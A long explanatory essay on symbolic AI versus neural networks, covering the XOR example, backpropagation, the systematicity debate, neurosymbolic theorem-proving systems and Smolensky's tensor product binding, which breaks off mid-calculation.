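# Neural networks versus symbolic AI, and whether learned systems escape their designers' framing

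## What symbol systems and neural networks are, and what their designers decide

Symbolic artificial intelligence and connectionism are two approaches to building intelligent machines, both about as old as the digital computer. Researchers in the symbolic tradition build symbol systems, which compute by applying explicit rules to discrete tokens. These tokens stand for things and combine into structured expressions, much as words combine into sentences. Connectionists explain or build intelligence with networks of simple units and use a learning procedure to adjust the strengths of the connections between units. The two camps have argued for decades over which approach better describes the human mind, which makes better machines, and how different the approaches are.

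Part of that argument is about where a system's abilities come from. People write the rules in a symbolic program, whereas training sets the numbers in a neural network. This has led some to think that learned systems find their own way of dividing up a problem. Critics reply that people still choose the network's inputs, what it can learn and what counts as success. A task with only four cases can show most of the disagreement.

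### One task as a written rule

The task has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The right answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Programmers call this "exclusive or", or XOR. A hallway light with a switch at each end can work this way, with the light on when the switches are in different positions.

A symbolic programmer writes the answer down:

*If A or B, and not both A and B, answer 1; otherwise answer 0.*

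The letters are tokens that stand for the inputs. "Or", "and" and "not" combine them into an expression whose parts are themselves expressions, and the machine works out the value of the whole from the values of the parts. The rule also holds for any pair of statements, so A can be "the door is open" and B "the alarm is on". Attaching a particular item to a role in this way is called variable binding.

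Such tokens can represent more than numbers. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's critical 1988 history of both approaches, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits could stand for features of the real world and that programs could serve as rules relating them. Newell and Simon later proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that this kind of symbol manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

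### The same task as a network

A neural network is made of units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that gives its strength. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, a unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum to get its own activation. With a threshold function, the unit fires (takes the value 1) if the sum reaches a set level, and otherwise takes the value 0. Input units take in the problem, output units give the answer, and any units in between are hidden units. A row of hidden units is a hidden layer.

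A neural network can compute XOR with two hidden units. Every connection from an input to a hidden unit has weight 1. One hidden unit, "any", fires if the inputs sum to at least 1, and the other, "both", fires if they sum to at least 2. The output is the activation of "any" minus that of "both".

| Inputs | Sum | "Any" unit | "Both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
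| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer is necessary here because no choice of weights lets a single threshold unit compute the same function. Suppose a single unit took the two inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off.

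*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) explains the difficulty in terms of similarity. A network with no hidden units gives similar outputs to similar inputs, but XOR requires the same output for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ in both values. Hidden units solve this by recoding the inputs. In the table, those two inputs produce an identical hidden pattern, so the output unit responds to both in the same way. The paper also notes that adding a third input, set to 1 only when the original two are both 1, would make the hidden units unnecessary. Whoever chooses the inputs can therefore do the recoding in advance.

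### Training by error correction

So far the network is as much a piece of handiwork as the rule, since a person picked its weights. Connectionists usually start from small random weights and correct them. For a network without hidden units the correction is simple. Present an input, compare the output o with the target t, and change each weight by

Δw = η (t − o) i

where i is the activation arriving along that connection and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the output was too low, weights from active inputs go up; if it was too high, they come down.

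A hidden unit has no target. Nobody tells the network what the "any" unit should have done, and the mathematicians Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had pointed out in 1969 that no equally dependable learning rule existed for networks with hidden units. The method that Rumelhart and colleagues put forward, backpropagation, works out an error signal for each hidden unit from the errors further on. It needs a smooth function in place of the threshold, because a threshold has no usable slope, and they mostly used an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Activations first pass forward through the network. The error signal for an output unit is then

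δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o)

and the signal for a hidden unit with activation h is

δ = h(1 − h) · (sum of each later unit's δ times the weight leading to it).

Each weight then changes by η times the δ of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. A hidden unit's share of the error is thus proportional to its influence on the units with errors. Repeating these small steps many times reduces the total squared error but is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible value.

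Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and failed only twice. One successful network, with a single hidden unit and extra connections straight from input to output, needed 558 sweeps through the four cases. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, counted this as 2,232 repetitions of a task that any programmer would find trivial, and wondered whether to be more impressed that the machine learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. He granted that no one had programmed it. Its builders had illustrated a solution with a hidden unit that comes on when both inputs are on, but training produced one that came on when neither was. On a larger version of the task, with four inputs, the hidden units in the designers' diagram counted the ones, while the trained units counted the zeros.

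### Distributed representation

In the hand-built network each hidden unit has a plain meaning, but in a trained network the hidden units often don't. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units to switch on the output that matched the active input. With only three hidden units, each input could not have its own. The network learned a different combination of activations for each input, roughly (0, 1, 0) for the second, (1, 1, 0) for the third and (1, 1, 1) for the fourth. For some inputs it used a half-active unit, although a code of zeros and ones would have been enough.

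A distributed representation is a pattern of activity over many units that together stands for something no single unit stands for. For many connectionists, the main goal was to produce useful internal representations. Hinton wrote in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that a major goal of the research was to find procedures by which units that are neither input nor output come to represent important features of a task. Such representations also add to the appeal of the subsymbolic hypothesis, which holds that an accurate account of thinking must be given below the level of whole concepts.

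### A short history

*Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) traces neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron in terms of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". By 1956 Newell and Simon had programmed a computer to solve puzzles and prove theorems with symbols. Frank Rosenblatt trained a perceptron, an early network with adjustable weights, to sort patterns into classes.

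In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of one-layer networks. Many readers wrongly took its conclusions to apply to neural networks in general. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, network research had shrunk to a few underfunded efforts by 1970. Symbolic AI flourished, and Papert describes expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, as its greatest success in fame and fortune over the following decade.

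The revival of neural networks came in 1986 with the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which included the backpropagation report as a chapter. In the 2010s, faster processors and larger datasets made it practical to train networks with many hidden layers, an approach called deep learning. Today's language models are based on a design called the transformer. Whitney (2026), in *NN Review*, dates the transformer to 2017 and large language models to 2018.

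### Transformers and large language models

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) stress in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea has changed little. Weighted connections still link simple units, and backpropagation still adjusts the weights. The scale is new, with up to trillions of weights and trillions of tokens of training text, and so is the transformer architecture. A transformer has attention heads, which use the content at one position in a text to determine which other positions to draw information from. In "dogs that chase the cat run", for example, the network can draw on "dogs" rather than "cat" when it predicts the verb. Large models also show in-context learning, which means they can often do a new task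 from a few worked examples in the text, without any change to their weights. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions or write out its reasoning in steps.

### What a learner can end up with, and what it prefers

The network in the XOR experiments was trained on all four possible cases, so it never had to handle a new one. In practice, learning systems are trained on only a sample of cases and must produce answers for the rest. Two terms describe what determines those answers.

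A learner's hypothesis space is the set of input-output rules it can end up with. For two inputs of 0 or 1, there are sixteen rules, since each of the four input combinations can have an output of 0 or 1. A single threshold unit can compute fourteen of them. It cannot learn the other two, XOR and its opposite, from any amount of data. A network with two hidden threshold units and adjustable weights can compute all sixteen.

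Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over others that fit the same training data. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a learner who knows only that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Two learners could make different guesses that both fit this example, such as "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, and "3,4 -> 3", which stays close to the characters already seen.

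Suppose a learner is trained on only three cases, in which (0, 0) gives 0 and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) give 1. Both OR and XOR fit these cases, but for (1, 1) OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0. A single threshold unit that gets the three cases right must answer 1, because it cannot compute XOR, so its builder determines the answer by leaving out the hidden layer. With hidden units, the network can learn either rule, and the result depends on the starting weights and the details of training. Either answer can follow from someone's choices without anyone having intended it.

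### Three levels of analysis

People who disagree about whether a system "follows rules" are often talking about different things. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementation level describes the material that carries out the procedure. Marr illustrated this with bird flight, an example Griffiths and colleagues retell. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how.

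The written rule and the network are the same at the computational level, because both compute whether two inputs differ. Their procedures look different, since the program evaluates a logical expression while the network counts and subtracts. Either could run on silicon, relays or other hardware.

Even the difference in procedure is less clear than it looks. The "any" unit computes "A or B", the "both" unit computes "A and B", and subtracting the second from the first amounts to "and not", so the hand-built network is the programmer's formula expressed in units. Some connectionists think the brain is a much larger network of this kind, one that implements a symbol processor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them implementational connectionists and contrasts them with radicals who would drop symbolic processing from cognitive science. The eight-item network, with its half-active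 units, is not so easily translated into a formula. We cannot tell from four cases which of these two networks a large trained network resembles.

### What the designers decide

The designer's framing is everything people choose for a learning system: the input encoding, the architecture, the learning rule, the data, the objective, the environment and the test of success. A symbolic programmer makes many of the same decisions and also writes the rule that leads from input to output. The right-hand column below shows what the trainers chose in the 1985 experiments on XOR.

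| Decision | Symbolic programmer | Network trainer, with the XOR choices |
|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | Chooses the tokens and what they stand for | Chooses what the input units measure: two units, each 0 or 1 |
| Architecture | Chooses the procedure that applies the rules | Chooses units and connections: one or more hidden units, with or without direct links to the output |
| Input-output rule | Writes it | Leaves it to training, within the hypothesis space |
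| Learning rule | Usually needs none | Chooses it: backpropagation, a learning rate, small random starting weights |
| Data | Supplies facts for the rules to work on | Chooses the examples: all four cases, with answers |
| Objective | States a goal or builds it into the rules | Chooses what training reduces: squared distance from the target |
| Environment | Chooses where the program runs and what reaches it | Chooses what the learner meets, and whether its outputs affect what comes next: the same four cases, whatever it answers |
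| Test of success | Chooses it | Chooses it: in one series, an error of 0.01 per case |

Training fills in one row of the table. In backpropagation, as Mitchell's (1997) machine-learning textbook describes it, the network structure is fixed and learning consists of choosing a value for each weight. A symbolic programmer spends the most effort on that row, so this is a large difference. But the other rows affect how training fills it in. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that going from two hidden units to thirty-two cut the average training needed for XOR from about 245 presentations to about 120. One of the two failed networks, trained at a learning rate of 0.25, had stuck at a point where it answered 0.5 to half the cases. Rumelhart and colleagues report that the system escapes from that point at rates of 0.5 or above. Chance also plays a part, since the trainers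 decided only that the starting weights would be small and random.

Designers who write a system's rules do not necessarily foresee what follows from them. Newell and Simon gave their program symbols and search methods, and the program found the proofs. Symbolic programs can also learn. Around 1970, Patrick Winston at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote one that learned concepts from examples, though someone still had to decide how to describe the examples, as in the first row of the table.

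The same rows apply to a large language model, but its developers control some more closely than others. They choose the architecture and the next-token objective exactly, but they choose the training text only by selecting and filtering sources, since no one reads trillions of tokens. Much of that text already has structure that other people put there. Griffiths and colleagues point out that these models train on language, mathematics and computer code, all of which they count as products of symbolic systems. After release, users add examples and instructions that the developers never saw. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, writing about far smaller networks, argued that a designer who restricts the hypothesis space makes generalisation possible only on the designer's terms, but with a language model it is harder to say who sets those terms.

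## The case for symbols

The written rule for XOR works for any pair of statements because A and B mark roles that different items can fill. Supporters of symbolic AI think general intelligence depends on this kind of structure. Newell and Simon proposed this as a scientific hypothesis about every intelligent system. Later writers argued from the narrower fact that human thoughts come in related groups. Supporters today mostly make an engineering argument, that networks need symbolic programs to work with.

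### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated the physical symbol system hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* in 1976. They defined such a system as a machine whose symbols are physical patterns, with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy the expressions built from them. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets them by carrying those processes out, as a computer does when it runs a program stored in its own memory.

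The hypothesis makes two separate claims about general intelligence, by which Newell and Simon meant intelligent action with the same scope as a human being's:

- **Sufficient:** any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised so as to show general intelligence.
- **Necessary:** any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

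Newell and Simon regarded both claims as empirical and said they could be false. They cited working programs as evidence for sufficiency, such as chess programs that had progressed from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs within ten or fifteen years. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers had asked people to think aloud while solving problems and had written programs that modelled the steps people reported. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as evidence, but this argument weakened in the 1980s, when connectionists began to offer worked-out models of their own.

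The sufficiency claim is only that some suitable organisation exists, and it gives no method for finding one. The necessity claim is hard to refute just by building a generally intelligent network, because Newell and Simon could reply that analysis would find a symbol system inside it. To show that they were wrong, someone would have to analyse the network and find no such system.

### The argument from systematicity

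Fodor and Pylyshyn, a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, gave the best-known argument that minds need symbols in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their subject was the human mind, though people have applied the argument to machines ever since. It runs as follows:

1. Thought is productive, which means that there is no fixed limit to the thoughts a person could in principle have. It is also systematic, so that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
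2. Structured symbols explain this by default. If both thoughts consist of the same parts and follow the same rule of combination, a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. A network can have both of these abilities, but it can just as well have one without the other. Networks therefore permit systematicity without explaining why minds always have it.
4. The mind is therefore a symbol system. If the brain is a network, the network is at best the machinery that implements the symbol system.

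The argument from productivity relies on an idealisation, that people's knowledge has no built-in limit and only their memory and attention run out. People do better at long sums with pencil and paper, which suggests that this is true of their knowledge of addition. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be given more memory without changing its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the machine itself. Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland doubted that human ability is unlimited even in principle, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they accepted that a connectionist might refuse the idealisation,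 and moved to an argument that didn't need it. Their point about memory is also weaker against a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the text it writes and rereads can grow, up to a maximum length, while the network stays the same.

The argument from systematicity does not assume that thought is unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone learning English by memorising a huge phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, since a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals are systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able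 to learn the reverse.

They made the same point about reasoning. A person who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence with four names, will also infer it from one with three. A network with a separate unit for each premise could draw the inference from some of these sentences and not others, in any pattern.

### Four sentences and a lookup table

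Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the argument to a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R means "saw", then aRb means that Ann saw Bill. A lookup table that lists the four sentences covers the whole language, and is probably the most efficient method for a language this small. But nothing about a table requires it to list all four sentences, and if we delete bRa, we still have a valid table.

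A table can hold any selection from the four sentences, so it could store any of sixteen languages. A grammar with one list of names and one rule, "any name, then R, then any name", can produce only four languages: all four sentences if both names are on the list, only aRa or only bRb if one name is, and nothing if the list is empty. None of these four languages contains aRb without bRa.

A mind that used the full table could behave exactly like one that used the grammar, since both would understand all four sentences. But Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation. If every mind we examined understood all four sentences, we'd want to know why none understood only three, and the table wouldn't explain that.

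A network with distributed representations need not resemble a table, however. The connectionist Paul Smolensky argued that a network would represent "coffee" differently in different contexts, so that its meaning in "can with coffee" would only resemble its meaning in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this made matters worse. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" has the same meaning throughout. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Smolensky accepted that symbols provide systematicity almost automatically, while networks need considerable ingenuity to achieve it. He proposed achieving it in networks with tensor products, a mathematical way of binding items to roles.

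### Networks as implementations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is easy to prove that a network can do anything a symbol processor can, because people can build networks that mimic a computer's circuits. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that carry out symbolic processing, but they denied that such a network would amount to a new theory of the mind. They compared it to geology, which nobody claims to have done away with by modeling the molecules in rocks and rivers. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of how the mind works, and if they explain it by implementing structured symbols, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

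Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion does not require the mind to store its rules as statements, although many connectionists thought it did. A computer with its whole program wired into its circuits is still symbolic if it works on structured tokens. So a network that follows a rule without containing a statement of it is not a counterexample.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much. If networks as such cannot account for systematicity, then neither can a network that implements a symbol system, and human thought could not be systematic, because the brain is a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that a network can be systematic, but that the explanation belongs to the symbolic level of description, whatever the underlying machinery. The dispute is then about which level of description explains systematicity.

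Psychologists may be disappointed to find that a neural network implements a symbol system, but the finding would be more interesting in a machine whose rules no one wrote. Some reports of symbol-like circuits suggest that training can produce such a system. If it did, Fodor and Pylyshyn would be right about how the network works, but the network would still have acquired its rules through training.

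### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, in *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), agreed that connectionism as such has no explanation of systematicity, but he argued that the symbolic theory has none either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his main example. A Turing machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane and several verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but never the reverse of any of them. The machine is compositional, because it builds its sentences from parts and the meaning of each sentence depends on the parts and their arrangement, but it is not systematic.

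The four-sentence language can show the same thing. Its grammar could have separate lists of names for the positions before and after R. If only a is on the first list and only b is on the second, the grammar produces aRb but not bRa, even though it is still a symbolic grammar with structured sentences. Allowing sentences to contain other sentences doesn't solve this. A grammar that lets us put "not" in front of any sentence guarantees that a system able to represent a sentence can also represent its denial, but not that the system can swap John and Mary.

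Aizawa took his standard of explanation from the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory could fit this fact with an added assumption that tied the two planets' movements to the Sun's, but it would have worked just as well without that assumption. In Copernicus's theory, the fact follows from the arrangement of the orbits. Aizawa argued that connectionists and symbolists both resemble Ptolemy, because each must add an assumption to rule out unsystematic versions of their theory. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, illustrates the connectionist's position with an imaginary case in which networks with an even number of units are systematic and networks with an odd number are not. Assuming that every brain has an even number would fit the facts but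 not explain them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a weaker version of the symbolic theory. They accept that someone can contrive a symbol system with gaps, but say that symbol systems are systematic *by default*. A grammar that allows only some names in the first position is more complex than one without gaps, because it needs an extra distinction between kinds of name, and whoever adds that distinction must justify it. They argue that networks have no such default and need strong architectural constraints to get the same result.

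This seems to me the best reply, but it changes the argument. The original complaint was that networks *could* be unsystematic, and anyone who uses the default defence accepts that symbol systems could be too. The question is then how easily each becomes systematic, which depends on how we measure simplicity and on what else shapes the system. In a learning system, this is a question about inductive bias. A network whose training favoured general rules over lists of cases might also be systematic by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that would make networks reliably systematic, and said that the only known one was symbolic architecture. Training is another candidate, but we would need experiments on whether networks combine familiar parts correctly to find out how reliable it is.

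Others have tried to improve the explanation or drop the demand for it. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, agree with Aizawa that both theories depend on ad hoc assumptions, and offer an alternative from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving maps. Phillips's review of Aizawa also suggests that planetary motion may be a poor model for explanations in cognitive science. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) argues that separating four meanings of "the systematicity of thought" can defuse the supposed conflict between systematicity and connectionism, although a harder challenge remains for networks. After almost four decades, the argument gives us a reason to expect structured symbols to be useful, but doesn't show that a system must have them.

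### Networks with symbolic partners

Many current supporters of symbolic AI accept that learned networks will remain in use but argue that they are not enough on their own. The best known is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Eponon and colleagues, he argues that robust AI requires systematic, compositional structure as well as learned representations, and that learning from data alone has fundamental limits. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a network with an explicit symbolic component, such as a search procedure or a proof checker.

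Eponon and colleagues make a related diagnosis, citing reports that language models specialised in mathematics could solve competition problems but failed when two elementary school problems were chained together. In their view, remedies such as prompting a model to write out its reasoning are like Ptolemy's extra assumption, because they correct the model's behaviour while its architecture still doesn't guarantee systematicity. They propose ReSynth, an architecture with separate parts for reasoning, identity and memory. However, Aizawa's argument also applies to symbolic components, so adding one would not by itself guarantee systematicity. Some of their evidence is also already out of date. They cite the persistent difficulty of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask a solver to work out a new visual rule from a few examples, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 97.5% for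 Claude Opus 5 on the original version.

Mathematics is a good place to test the case for hybrids because finding a proof and checking one are very different tasks. Newell and Simon made this distinction in 1976, when they wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. Their example was chess, in which anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but no known procedure simply generates winning moves. The question for hybrids is which of these tasks needs explicit symbols.

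*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that uses a symbolic engine both to write proofs and to generate about 100 million training examples for its language model. The engine applies rules of geometry and algebra to the given facts and derives everything it can. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. On 30 geometry problems adapted from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the engine alone solved 14 and the combined system solved 25. The language model's suggestions therefore made a large difference, but the engine supplied the deductions and guaranteed that they were valid.

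In AlphaProof, from the same company, the network does more of the work of finding proofs. It proposes steps in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Accepted proofs become training data, so Lean also helps train the network. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

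A year later, AI systems could win a medal without this arrangement. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Olympiad coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its own. The scores are hard to compare with 2024's, because the seven-point difference amounts to one problem and the problems were different. It matters more that the systems reached this level by writing proofs in words. The companies' announcements did not make clear whether a proof checker was used in training.

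In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Hundreds of research papers are much harder to check by hand than six olympiad answers, which a panel can read closely, knowing what a correct solution looks like. With a Lean proof, readers don't have to trust the model or its owner about each step.

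| System | What finds the proof | What checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | A symbolic engine, with suggestions from a network | The symbolic engine | 25 of 30 past geometry problems |
| AlphaProof and the improved AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Networks working in formal languages, with a symbolic engine for geometry | Lean, or the symbolic engine | 28 of 42 points |
| Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model, 2025 | A network writing in ordinary language | Human graders | 35 of 42 points each |
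| OpenAI's unreleased model, 2026 | The model, by a process that a finished proof does not reveal | Lean, for many of the results | 722 manuscripts |

The 2025 results count strongly against the claim that a network needs a separate symbolic engine to *find* difficult proofs. They don't refute Newell and Simon, who could say that the network implements a symbol system internally, or that the network and its written reasoning together form one. The models did write and reread structured expressions in a language that people invented. But this is a different claim from saying that networks need a symbolic partner, and it doesn't help an engineer decide whether to add one.

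The case for symbols is much stronger in checking. A proof checker applies the same explicit rules to every proof, however it was found and however persuasively it is written. But a checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal theorem. A mathematician still has to decide whether that theorem matches the meaning of the original question.

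## The case for learned networks

A proof checker works because mathematicians can state the rules of inference in full. Most people effortlessly recognise faces and notice when a sentence sounds slightly wrong, but nobody can state the rules for doing either. Connectionists think that abilities like these make up most of intelligence, and that rules describe them only roughly.

### Intuition below the level of concepts

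Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished two ways of using knowledge. Scientists, lawmakers and teachers put knowledge into explicit rules so that different people, even those with little experience of the subject, can apply them and get the same result. A beginner in physics follows such rules one at a time, and an ordinary computer does the same faster and without mistakes. But an experienced physicist often just sees the answer. Smolensky attributed this to an "intuitive processor", which he thought was also responsible for perception, fluent speech, practised movement and nearly all other skilled performance.

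Symbolic theorists had generally assumed that intuition follows unconscious rules, which use much the same concepts as conscious ones. Smolensky rejected this assumption. AI programs built on it seemed too brittle to model real expertise, and writing down the rules seemed impractical in areas such as common sense. Even definitions can miss cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defining a tiger as a large black and orange feline leaves out albino tigers. Smolensky admitted that the connectionist alternative rested on a hunch, and he thought a serious empirical assessment was at least a decade away.

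Smolensky's alternative, the subsymbolic hypothesis, describes the intuitive processor as a network. Its state at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and numerical equations determine how the list changes. A concept such as "tiger" is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He concluded that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally possible only at the level of the units, not at the level of concepts.

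Rumelhart and McClelland's network for the past tense of English verbs often behaves as if it were following the rule "add -ed", but no component of the network applies that rule. Young children often say "went" correctly, then go through a period of saying "goed", and later return to "went". On a symbolic account, the child has learned the rule and is applying it too widely. In the network, one set of weights has to produce the past tense of every verb. Weights that yield "went" when the network has learned a few mostly irregular verbs no longer do so once many regular verbs have strengthened the connections that produce "-ed". The network then needs further practice to build connections that cancel the ending for "go". Its designers influenced this result by moving it from a mainly irregular vocabulary to a mainly regular one. Critics also pointed out that it handled some new regular verbs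 badly.

Smolensky compared the relation between networks and symbolic rules to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Newton's laws work very well for planets and billiard balls, and quantum theory explains why they work there and where they fail. Similarly, a theory of networks should explain when a symbolic rule is a good approximation. A program, by contrast, describes exactly what the circuits running it compute. Smolensky accepted that his research programme would have been defeated if connectionist models merely implemented exact symbolic programs.

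He accepted that people sometimes follow rules. In his account, a network that could process language could store a rule as a pattern of activity, then retrieve it and act on it. With enough practice, the network's other connections would do the task before the rule was retrieved. He imagined such a system writing a mathematical proof, using intuition to suggest the steps and explicit rules to check them. AlphaProof later divided the work in a similar way, although its checker was a separate program.

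### What nobody tells the hidden units

Training sets no target values for hidden units. Smolensky wrote that the network itself "decides" (his quotation marks) what they compute. This is much of why learning appeals to connectionists. A hidden unit can come to respond to a feature that has no name, whereas programmers can use only the distinctions that occur to them. Smolensky hoped that researchers could analyse trained hidden units to find out how a subject divides up below the level of ordinary concepts.

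Trainers still have heavy indirect control over the hidden units. Training adjusts these units to reduce errors that the trainers have defined, on inputs that the trainers have encoded. Smolensky acknowledged that modellers usually borrowed their input features from existing theories, and that the similarities among the chosen patterns largely determined how a model would generalise. The past-tense network received verbs as combinations of phonetic features that linguists had already worked out. It had no hidden units, so training could only adjust the connections from those features to the features of the past tense.

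### Binding names to roles

Smolensky also listed serious doubts about his own side, including whether networks had enough computational power for high-level thought. Variable binding was a large part of the problem. To meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, a network must be able to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" and keep them distinct.

Suppose two units represent names, with John as (1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1). Adding the two patterns gives (1, 1) for "John loves Mary". It also gives (1, 1) for "Mary loves John", because the order of addition makes no difference. The network has recorded who is involved and lost who loves whom. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.)

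Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a solution that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Roles get patterns too, over a separate set of units: agent, the one who loves, is (1, 0), and patient, the one who is loved, is (0, 1). To bind a name to a role, multiply every number in the name's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. The result is a grid with a row for each name unit and a column for each role unit, called the tensor product and written with the sign ⊗. To represent a whole sentence, add its grids. With a semicolon between rows:

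John loves Mary = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

Mary loves John = Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The grids differ, and we can recover the name that fills a role from the role's pattern. To find the agent, we multiply each row of the grid by the agent role's pattern, (1, 0), number by number, and add up the results. For the first sentence, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is John. The second grid gives (0, 1), which is Mary.

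With patterns this simple, each cell of the grid is just a unit reserved for one pairing, such as "John as agent". The multiplication is then "utterly trivial", as Smolensky said in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. The method is more interesting with overlapping patterns. Keep John and agent as they were, but let Mary and patient both be (0.6, 0.8). "John loves Mary" becomes

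[1 0; 0 0] + [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] = [1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

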